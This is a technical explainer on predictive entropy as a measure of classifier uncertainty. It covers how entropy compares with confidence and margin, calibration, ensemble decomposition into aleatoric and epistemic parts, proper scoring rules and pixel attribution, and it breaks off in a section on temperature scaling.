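# Predictive entropy as a measure of classifier uncertainty, and its attribution to input pixels

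## What predictive entropy is and how it differs from confidence

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a classifier's output is. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "horse". Most classifiers also output a probability for every class, and predictive entropy combines those probabilities into one number. The number is zero when a single class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability.

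Engineers use measures of this kind to decide when a program should hand a case to a person, which unlabelled examples are worth labelling, and whether new data have drifted from the training data. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) lists all three uses and notes that researchers have put far more work into explaining predictions than into explaining the uncertainty around them. A small body of work tries to identify which parts of an input the uncertainty comes from, which for images means dividing the entropy among the pixels. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) did this for a photograph from a task of classifying dogs and cats, and the regions that raised the entropy included a leash and a human hand.

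### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a neural network with K classes computes K real numbers, one for each class. These are the logits. A logit can be negative or larger than one, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. A difference of 1 always makes one class about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

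Dividing all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, does change the probabilities. With T = 2, the same logits give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, a flatter distribution, while a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. Temperature changes the gap between the top class's probability and the others, but never which class comes first for a given image.

For an image x, the predictive entropy is

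H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where a class of probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log pₖ is often called the surprise of outcome k: it is zero for an outcome that was certain and grows without limit as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit; one bit is about 0.693 nats. The example above has an entropy of 0.83 nats at the original temperature and 1.02 nats at T = 2.

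Watson and colleagues describe this as a plug-in formula because it uses the classifier's own probabilities in place of the true ones, which are unknown. The entropy therefore describes the model's output. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class, the entropy is very low and gives no indication of the mistake.

The lower limit of H is 0, which occurs only when one class has probability 1. A softmax with finite logits never assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the zeros in the examples below stand for negligible probabilities. The upper limit is log K, which can be proved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same classes, this divergence is D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), a standard measure of how far p lies from q. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are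 the same. If q gives every class probability 1/K, then D(p‖q) = log K − H, so H cannot exceed log K and equals it only when p is also uniform.

The maximum entropy for K classes is log K, which rises slowly from 0.69 nats for two classes to 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. An entropy of 0.69 therefore means a uniform prediction in a two-class task but a fairly concentrated one in a thousand-class task. Some papers, including *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), divide entropy by log K to compare tasks with different numbers of classes. This puts every value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.69 nats becomes 1 for two classes, 0.30 for ten and 0.10 for a thousand.

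The formula comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain an outcome is, given only the probabilities, and he set three conditions. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first plus that of the second multiplied by the probability that the second arises. He proved that only −Σ p log p meets all three conditions, up to a constant factor that sets the unit.

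In 1994 David Lewis and William Gale proposed uncertainty sampling, in which people label the examples from an unlabelled pool that a partly trained classifier is least certain about. Entropy became a common way to measure that uncertainty. IEEE's *Active learning* still describes uncertainty sampling as the default strategy in active learning, against which researchers measure every new method. It lists three uncertainty scores: one based on the top probability, one on the gap between the top two, and predictive entropy.

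### Entropy, confidence and margin

In this literature, confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest softmax output, and other papers call it the maximum softmax probability. The margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest probabilities. High confidence and a wide margin both suggest low uncertainty, whereas high entropy suggests high uncertainty, so comparing entropy with either measure requires reversing the sign of one of the two.

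Shannon's third condition shows exactly where entropy and confidence part. Write c for the confidence, and think of the prediction as two successive questions: is the answer the top class, and if not, which of the others is it? The condition then gives

H = h(c) + (1 − c) · H_rest

Here h(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability c, and H_rest is the entropy of the remaining classes after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The first term depends only on the confidence, so anything entropy adds to confidence comes from the second term, which measures how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

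With two classes, such as dogs and cats, there is only one class besides the top one, so H_rest is zero and H = h(c). That function falls steadily as c rises from 0.5 to 1, so entropy and confidence always rank inputs in the same order of uncertainty. The margin also gives this ranking, because for two classes it is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of either class. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates the entropy as log 2 minus half the squared margin. The approximation is very good near an even split but poor for confident predictions. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it agrees with the exact value, 0.673, to three decimals, while for 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.373 and the true entropy is 0.325.

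With three classes, the measures can disagree. The distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, so they have the same first term, 0.67 nats. In the first distribution, all the remaining probability is on one class, so the second term is zero. In the second, it is split evenly between two classes, which adds 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28 nats and brings the entropy to 0.95. But the second distribution also has the larger margin, 0.4 compared with 0.2, so by that measure it is the more certain prediction.

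With more than two classes, one prediction can have both higher confidence and higher entropy than another. For example, (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has higher confidence than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), but its entropy is also higher, at 1.23 nats against 0.69. Confidence and margin can disagree too. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) constructs a pair in which (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) has the higher confidence and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) has the larger margin. Entropy agrees with confidence on this pair, since the first prediction has the lower entropy, at 0.72 nats against 1.00.

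| Class probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) | exp(entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.23 | 3.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.05 |
| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.72 |

The last column gives the exponential of the entropy, which is an effective number of classes. A distribution with an entropy of H nats is as uncertain as an even choice among exp(H) classes. An even split between two classes has an effective number of exactly 2, and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has one of 3.41.

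Predictions with the same confidence can have very different entropies. At a confidence of 0.6, the entropy is lowest, at 0.67 nats, when one other class has all the remaining probability. It is highest, at 0.67 + 0.4 · log(K − 1) nats, when all the other classes share the remainder equally. With a thousand classes this maximum is 3.44 nats, so a confidence of 0.6 can correspond to anywhere from two to thirty-one effective classes.

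### Which decisions call for which measure

In selective classification, a classifier may either answer or abstain, and all wrong answers count equally. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) formalises this with a score and a threshold. The classifier answers when the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise, and an ideal score would rank every correct prediction above every incorrect one. If the class probabilities are right, the chance of error on an image is exactly one minus the confidence, because the classifier answers with the most probable class and only the total probability of the other classes matters. Abstaining on the images with the lowest confidence is then the best policy. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) states this as a theorem, under the condition that the confidence equals the true probability of being correct for each input.

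Basing this decision on entropy can give the wrong result, even when every probability is exact. For the two five-class distributions above, the predicted class will be correct 60% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. A program that had to reject one by entropy would reject the first, even though its prediction is more likely to be correct.

Entropy is the natural measure when what matters is how uncertain the class still is. A technician who must order tests until the class is known needs to know whether two candidates remain or thirty. The same is true of anyone choosing which image to have labelled, because a label provides more information when the class was more uncertain. Ko (2016), in the lecture slides *Active Learning*, criticises the margin because it ignores most of the output distribution when there are many classes, while entropy extends to any number of classes. The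 margin is useful when the choice is mainly between two leading candidates, for instance when new labels should sharpen the boundary between two similar species and the other classes don't matter.

None of the three scores depends on what the classes are. Entropy stays the same if the runners-up swap probabilities, so a split between two breeds of terrier counts the same as a split between a terrier and a lorry. When some mistakes are much worse than others, a decision-maker needs the full list of probabilities and a measure of how bad each mistake would be.

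Real networks don't produce exact probabilities, so theory can't determine which score is best for them. Kuboyama compared the three scores as rules for abstaining, using five types of network that others had already trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The choice of score affected only the order in which the program accepted the predictions, which Kuboyama evaluated with an area measure that penalises an error more heavily the earlier the program accepts it. Each score was best at least once in the first four combinations of network and dataset. To identify the best score exactly, Kuboyama's procedure had to read the true labels of 68 to 91% of the 10,000 test images across all ten combinations. Confidence is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only for an ideal classifier, and anyone using a particular network has to test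 the scores on it.

Work on attributing uncertainty to pixels has mostly settled on entropy, and two of its properties help explain why. Entropy combines the scores of all the classes, which is why, according to Perez and colleagues, it can identify pixels that confuse the model. It also varies smoothly with the logits, whereas confidence has a kink wherever two classes tie for the highest score. Those ties are the uncertain cases that gradient-based attribution is meant to explain.

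### Calibration

Whether a confidence of 0.8 deserves to be taken at its word is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predictions turn out right. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence, or in symbols

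P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A finite test set contains few predictions at any exact confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin holds half the predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and a second bin holds the other half, with 0.65 and 0.60, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

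Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks had become overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a small, older network with five layers closely matched its accuracy. A modern network with 110 layers was more accurate, but its average confidence substantially exceeded its accuracy. Calibration was worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used a training technique called batch normalisation, or were trained with weaker penalties on large weights. To correct the overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. This worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

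That finding is now dated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, notably those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters on which earlier image networks relied. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident on images like those they were trained on. However, a correction fitted on clean images may still fail when the images change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images with simulated cloud added. For one model under heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the temperature had been fitted on images without cloud.

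A well-calibrated classifier can still have uninformative or inaccurate entropy, for two reasons. First, calibration is an average over many images. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every image is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy is always 2.30 nats and can't distinguish one image from another. Second, the usual definition of calibration covers only the top class. Suppose the true frequencies of three classes in a group of images are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a classifier outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for every image in the group. Its confidence is exactly right, but its entropy is 0.95 nats instead of the 0.67 that the correct probabilities would give, because calibrating the confidence does not constrain H_rest.

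Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are three classes. *Knowing When to Answer* treats it as preserving that ranking, and therefore as useless for deciding when to abstain, but this is always true only for two classes. Suppose a classifier gives two images the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). At T = 2 their confidences become 0.55 and 0.46, so the first image ranks higher, while at T = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.82, so the second does. The order changes because a high temperature gives more weight to the small probabilities of many other classes, while at a low temperature confidence depends mostly on how close the second most likely class is to the first.

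### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

A classifier may spread its probability over several classes because the image is ambiguous. A blurred digit could be a 4 or a 9, for example, and no amount of further training would settle it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The classifier may also spread its probability because the training data included nothing like the image, in which case its answer is largely an accident of how training went. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Either kind can produce the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), so they can't be distinguished from a single probability vector.

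An ensemble offers a way to separate them. It can be several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, or several random samples of one network, such as those made by switching off random units on each run (Monte Carlo dropout). Each of the M members produces its own probabilities, and the ensemble's prediction is their average. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the members to doctors. Several doctors may each tell a patient that the case is too unclear to diagnose, or they may each give a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others. The patient should be unsure in both cases, and the averaged opinion might look identical, but the sensible next step could be very different.

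To put this in a formula, write pᵐ for the probabilities from member m and p̄ for their average. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). Because p̄ₖ is the mean of the members' values for class k, the total can be written as a mean over members:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖᵐ log p̄ₖ

The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies:

(1/M) Σₘ H(pᵐ) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖᵐ log pₖᵐ

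Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the epistemic part:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pᵐ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖᵐ log(pₖᵐ / p̄ₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ D(pᵐ‖p̄)

The remainder is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their mean. Because of this, it is never negative and is zero only if all members output the same probabilities, so it serves as a measure of disagreement.

If one member of a two-member ensemble predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so 0.325 of the total is aleatoric and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total stay the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), the total is again 0.693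 nats, but each member's entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

The split of total entropy into an aleatoric part and a remainder is an old identity from information theory. Suppose we draw a member at random and then draw a label from that member's probabilities. The total is the entropy of the label when we don't know which member was drawn, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy when we do. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the member. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with coins. A friend secretly picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 99% of the time, with equal probability, and tosses it. If we know which coin was picked, the entropy of the toss is 0.693 nats for the fair coin and about 0.06 for the biased one, or 0.375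 on average. If we don't know, the probability of heads is 0.745 and the entropy is 0.568 nats. The mutual information between the toss and the coin is the difference, about 0.19 nats.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the use of this decomposition in machine learning to MacKay (1992), Houlsby et al. (2011) and Depeweg et al. (2018). It describes the epistemic part as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues that the other part reflects uncertainty in the data. Fixing one hypothesis removes any doubt over which hypothesis is true, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from the data. Since nobody knows the right hypothesis, one averages this entropy over the candidates. Researchers dispute how well the two parts match these interpretations in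 practice.

By this formula, a single network's epistemic uncertainty is always zero, however little it has learned, because there are no other members' predictions to compare with its own. An ensemble of M members can have at most log M nats of epistemic uncertainty. For five members the limit is 1.61 nats, even in a task with a thousand classes, where the total uncertainty can reach 6.91 nats. The result also depends on how varied the members are, which Heiss and colleagues point out is a by-product of choices such as the learning rate and batch size, usually made for other reasons.

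The same subtraction works for confidence, but it detects less disagreement. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), which average to (0.75, 0.25). One minus the confidence is 0.25 for the average, and the mean of the members' values, 0.1 and 0.4, is also 0.25. The difference is zero even though the members disagree, whereas the difference in entropy is 0.06 nats. Confidence gives a nonzero epistemic part only when the members differ over which class is most likely.

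Papers use these names differently. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) calls predictive entropy the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and computes it on the averaged prediction, which is what Watson and colleagues call the total. For the members that contradict each other above, aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.69 nats under the first usage and 0.33 under the second. Below, "total" always means the entropy of the averaged prediction.

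### Attribution maps, reference images and completeness

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The output is usually the probability of one class, such as "dog", and the map shows which parts of the image raise or lower that probability. Perez and colleagues use the entropy as the output instead, so a positive number marks a pixel that raises the uncertainty and a negative number marks one that lowers it. The aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty can each have a map as well.

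A contribution must be relative to something, so many methods compare the image with a reference image, which other papers call a baseline and Perez and colleagues call a fiducial. A plain black image is a common choice. Perez and colleagues prefer a counterfactual image, a realistic image similar to the original but one the classifier is nearly certain about.

Completeness is the property that the contributions add up to the difference in output between the image and its reference. For an image x, a reference x⁰ and contributions aᵢ, it requires

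Σᵢ aᵢ = H(x) − H(x⁰)

The right-hand side depends heavily on the reference. Suppose a classifier of dogs against cats is evenly split on a photograph, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the reference has zero entropy, the contributions add up to 0.69 and the map accounts for all of the uncertainty. If the reference is a black image on which the classifier is also evenly split, the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly, even though the prediction for the photograph is as uncertain as a two-class task allows. Completeness also fixes only the sum. In the first case, a map that gave all 0.69 to the top-left pixel would satisfy it, so a method needs another principle for dividing the sum among the pixels.

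## Whether entropy tracks real uncertainty

A map that divides entropy among pixels cannot be more informative than the entropy itself. How useful entropy is depends on what the formula measures mathematically and on whether high values coincide with mistakes and unfamiliar images, which only experiments can show.

### Entropy as an expected penalty

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the surprise of the correct class y, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the forecast gave that class. Most classifiers are trained to minimise this penalty. A score is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by announcing the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other announcement would raise it. When the announced probabilities p are correct, the expected logarithmic penalty is the average surprise,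 which is the entropy of p, and no other forecast would lower it.

Other proper scores lead to other measures. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)², where oₖ is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the rest. Expanding the square gives 1 − 2p_y + Σ pₖ². Since the average of p_y under p is Σ pₖ², the expected score is 1 − Σ pₖ², which is the probability that two labels drawn independently from p differ. The zero-one score counts errors, and its expected value is 1 − max p, or one minus the confidence.

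*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) applies the same reasoning to ensembles. The total uncertainty is the expected penalty for predicting the average of the members' predictions. The aleatoric part is the expected penalty if the forecaster first learned which member was right, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two penalties. With the logarithmic score, these are the familiar entropy terms. The table applies all three scores to an ensemble whose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

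| Score | Measure of uncertainty | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ p log p | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p² | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% |

The epistemic share of the ensemble's uncertainty ranges from 53% to 80% depending on the penalty, although the predictions are the same. An ensemble's epistemic share therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a penalty.

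The choice also affects which predictions a program should reject. Suppose the program accepts predictions one at a time, starting with the least uncertain, and after each one we average the penalty over everything accepted so far. The first prediction counts in every average and the last in only one, so the best order is from lowest to highest expected penalty. Hofman and colleagues prove this and conclude that the uncertainty measure should come from the same score as the penalty. This again makes confidence the right measure for counting errors, and entropy the right one for the logarithmic penalty.

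They tested the result with a random forest, an ensemble of 20 decision trees, on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from map data. When the penalty was the number of errors, the area under the resulting curve was 0.204 for confidence, 0.217 for the Brier measure and 0.234 for entropy, where lower is better. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.004, so confidence was clearly best. With the logarithmic penalty, entropy did better than confidence (0.916 against 0.942), but the runs varied by about 0.02 and the Brier measure did as well as entropy.

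### The objection to the split

Entropy is usually divided into average entropy, meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that measures of each kind should have, and argued that these two lack several of them.

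One of these properties is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. In a two-class task, a common way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every probability of the positive class, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. The total entropy is then 0.693 nats, and the average entropy over these possibilities, which counts as ambiguity in the data, is 0.5 nats. This leaves only 0.193 nats for the epistemic part, even though the learner hasn't seen any data.

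Another learner might believe that the probability is either 0 or 1 and consider both equally likely. This learner knows a lot, namely that the label is not random, yet the epistemic part is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if the predictions shift without spreading further apart, and mutual information doesn't satisfy this either. If two members give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the positive class, their epistemic uncertainty is 0.02 nats. If they give 0.8 and 1.0, the gap is the same but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.07 nats. Mutual information is approximately half the sum, over classes, of the variance of the members' probabilities divided by their mean, so disagreement about an improbable class counts for more. *Not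 Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses this approximation to divide epistemic uncertainty by class.

Another criticism of mutual information appears to be mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state that it can fail to grow when beliefs spread out around the same mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this. But entropy is concave, so moving the members further from an unchanged mean lowers their average entropy and leaves the total entropy as it was. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it can only rise. Hofman and colleagues, all three of whom co-wrote the original critique, state this result for every strictly proper score.

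The result also shows that no measure can both always rise with spread and be greatest when the learner knows nothing. The belief that the probability is either 0 or 1 has the same mean as complete ignorance, 0.5, but is more spread out, so any measure that always rises with spread must rank it above complete ignorance.

The criticism of the aleatoric part is harder to answer. Average entropy is supposed to measure ambiguity in the data, but it is computed from the ensemble members' predictions, which depend on how much they have learned. An untrained ensemble might assign equal probability to every class for every image, even images that anyone could label easily. Wimmer and colleagues point out that average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ambiguity.

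They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even when the images are ambiguous.

Their experiments support these concerns. They trained on growing shares of standard image datasets, using both ensembles of ten networks and an approximation that samples variants of a single network. More training data can't change how ambiguous the test images are, but the aleatoric estimate fell as the data grew in three of four cases. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and aleatoric uncertainty rose, but epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low. Total uncertainty changed roughly as expected throughout. The evidence is therefore stronger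 against splitting predictive entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts than against predictive entropy itself.

### Replies and alternative measures

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that a measure of uncertainty follows from the choice of a strictly proper score, so lists of desirable properties are the wrong starting point. In their view, measures that disagree reflect different scores. Under the logarithmic score, for instance, a change in probability from 0.8 to 1.0 matters more than one from 0.4 to 0.6, so mutual information should treat the two changes differently.

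Their derivation reverses the usual way of evaluating a model. Normally we draw labels from the world and score the model's probabilities. They draw labels from the model and score the true class frequencies, written here as π. For an ensemble with average prediction p̄, the expected logarithmic penalty is

−Σₖ p̄ₖ log πₖ = D(p̄‖π) + epistemic + aleatoric

The last two terms are the usual parts of the entropy. The first, which Alamri and colleagues call the bias, is the divergence of the ensemble's prediction from the true class probabilities, so computing it requires knowing those probabilities. Suppose an image is evenly ambiguous between two classes but every member predicts (0.99, 0.01). The entropy is then 0.06 nats and its epistemic part is zero, while the bias is 0.64 nats.

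This explains where the standard measures come from, but it doesn't make the aleatoric estimate more accurate for a poorly trained ensemble. It also shows that entropy leaves out any error that all the members share, because such an error contributes to neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part.

Another response is to replace entropy with variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If p̄ₖ is the members' average probability for class k, the total uncertainty for that class is p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ). The aleatoric part is the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of pₖ across them. Summing each quantity over the classes gives the Brier measures in the table above.

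Variance solves the problem of shifted predictions, since it is 0.01 both for members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 and for members that predict 0.8 and 1.0. It still doesn't give complete ignorance the highest value, because it is 0.083 when every probability is equally plausible and 0.25 when only 0 and 1 are. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* nevertheless adopts variance on the grounds that it avoids all the violations the paper lists, including this one.

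Entropy nevertheless remains in use. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (July 2026) describes the entropy split as standard for active learning, deciding when to abstain and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the approach based on proper scores to models that generate images, audio and text.

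### Catching mistakes and unfamiliar images

Researchers usually test whether an uncertainty score ranks a classifier's mistakes above its correct predictions. They sort the test images from most to least uncertain and move a threshold down the list. At each threshold, they plot the share of all mistakes above it against the share of all correct predictions above it, which produces the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

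For example, suppose two mistakes have entropies of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct predictions have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The mistake has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a mistake and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so a badly calibrated score can still have a high AUROC. To test whether entropy detects unfamiliar images, researchers replace the mistakes with images from another dataset.

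In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed confidence as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, and it has remained hard to beat. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared confidence with entropy on CIFAR-10, using a network that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.9230 for confidence and 0.9233 for entropy, not a meaningful difference, especially from a single training run. A third score, which measured how far the network's internal representation of an image was from the average for its predicted class, reached only 0.8224. Combining all three scores gave 0.8814, worse than confidence or entropy alone.

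CIFAR-10 is a poor dataset for finding differences between confidence and entropy. The two measures rank two-class predictions identically, and Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that the uncertainty on CIFAR-10 usually involves only a few of the ten classes. The measures can differ more on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand classes.

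*A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports error detection on several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. On photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion, confidence had an AUROC between 0.849 and 0.863, while GEN, a generalised form of entropy, had one between 0.807 and 0.824. Doctor, a score built on Σ p² like the Brier measure, was within 0.002 of confidence in every test. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, confidence dropped to 0.698 and GEN to 0.670. GEN is not Shannon's formula, so its lower scores are only indirect evidence about predictive entropy, but they fit the theory that confidence is suited to tasks that count errors.

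The order changes for unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those of three other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for an ensemble of five networks, with epistemic uncertainty taken from each of the three scores.

| Unfamiliar images | Logarithmic | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
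| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The logarithmic version is mutual information, which did best here despite the theoretical objections. The zero-one version did much worse because it measures only disagreement over the top class. But the same property helped in active learning, where Hofman and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to choose which images to label. There, the zero-one version led to the lowest error for a given number of labels because it excludes disagreements that couldn't change the predicted class.

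These results compare epistemic parts with one another, so they don't show whether total entropy is better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar images. They also depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose, as Hofman and colleagues acknowledge. The familiar images in such tests are mostly unambiguous, which makes the task easier. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites 2025 work by Tomov and others in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty performed close to chance once the data contained substantial ambiguity.

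### How a network can be certain and wrong

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, some mistakes have very low entropy. One cause is that training can keep pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 long after the predicted classes have stopped changing. This happens because, once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than one lowers the logarithmic penalty further.

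Misleading cues are another cause. If only dogs wore leashes in the training photographs, a network may give a cat on a leash a high probability of being a dog. An ensemble may not reveal the problem, because all its members learned from the same photographs and may rely on the same cue. The error is then part of the bias term, which entropy doesn't include.

Entropy can also be misleadingly low for inputs far from the training data. Many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its logits are z(x) = Vx + b for some matrix V and vector b. There are only finitely many patterns of active units, and as an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the pattern eventually stops changing. The logits are then αVx + b, and the gaps between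 them grow in proportion to α. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the probability of one class approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a ReLU network's predictive entropy falls towards zero as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, under a mild condition on the matrices of the network's linear regions. With two classes, if the gap between the logits is 0.5 and grows in proportion to the distance, the entropy falls from 0.66 nats to 0.04 at ten times the distance. Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph can't move arbitrarily far, and the theorem doesn't imply that networks are confident about every unfamiliar photograph. But it does mean that we can't count on entropy to rise as images become less like the training data.

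### Temperature scaling and joint calibration

Temperature scaling can correct entropy that is too low or too high without changing the predicted class. As the temperature T rises, the entropy changes at the rate

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

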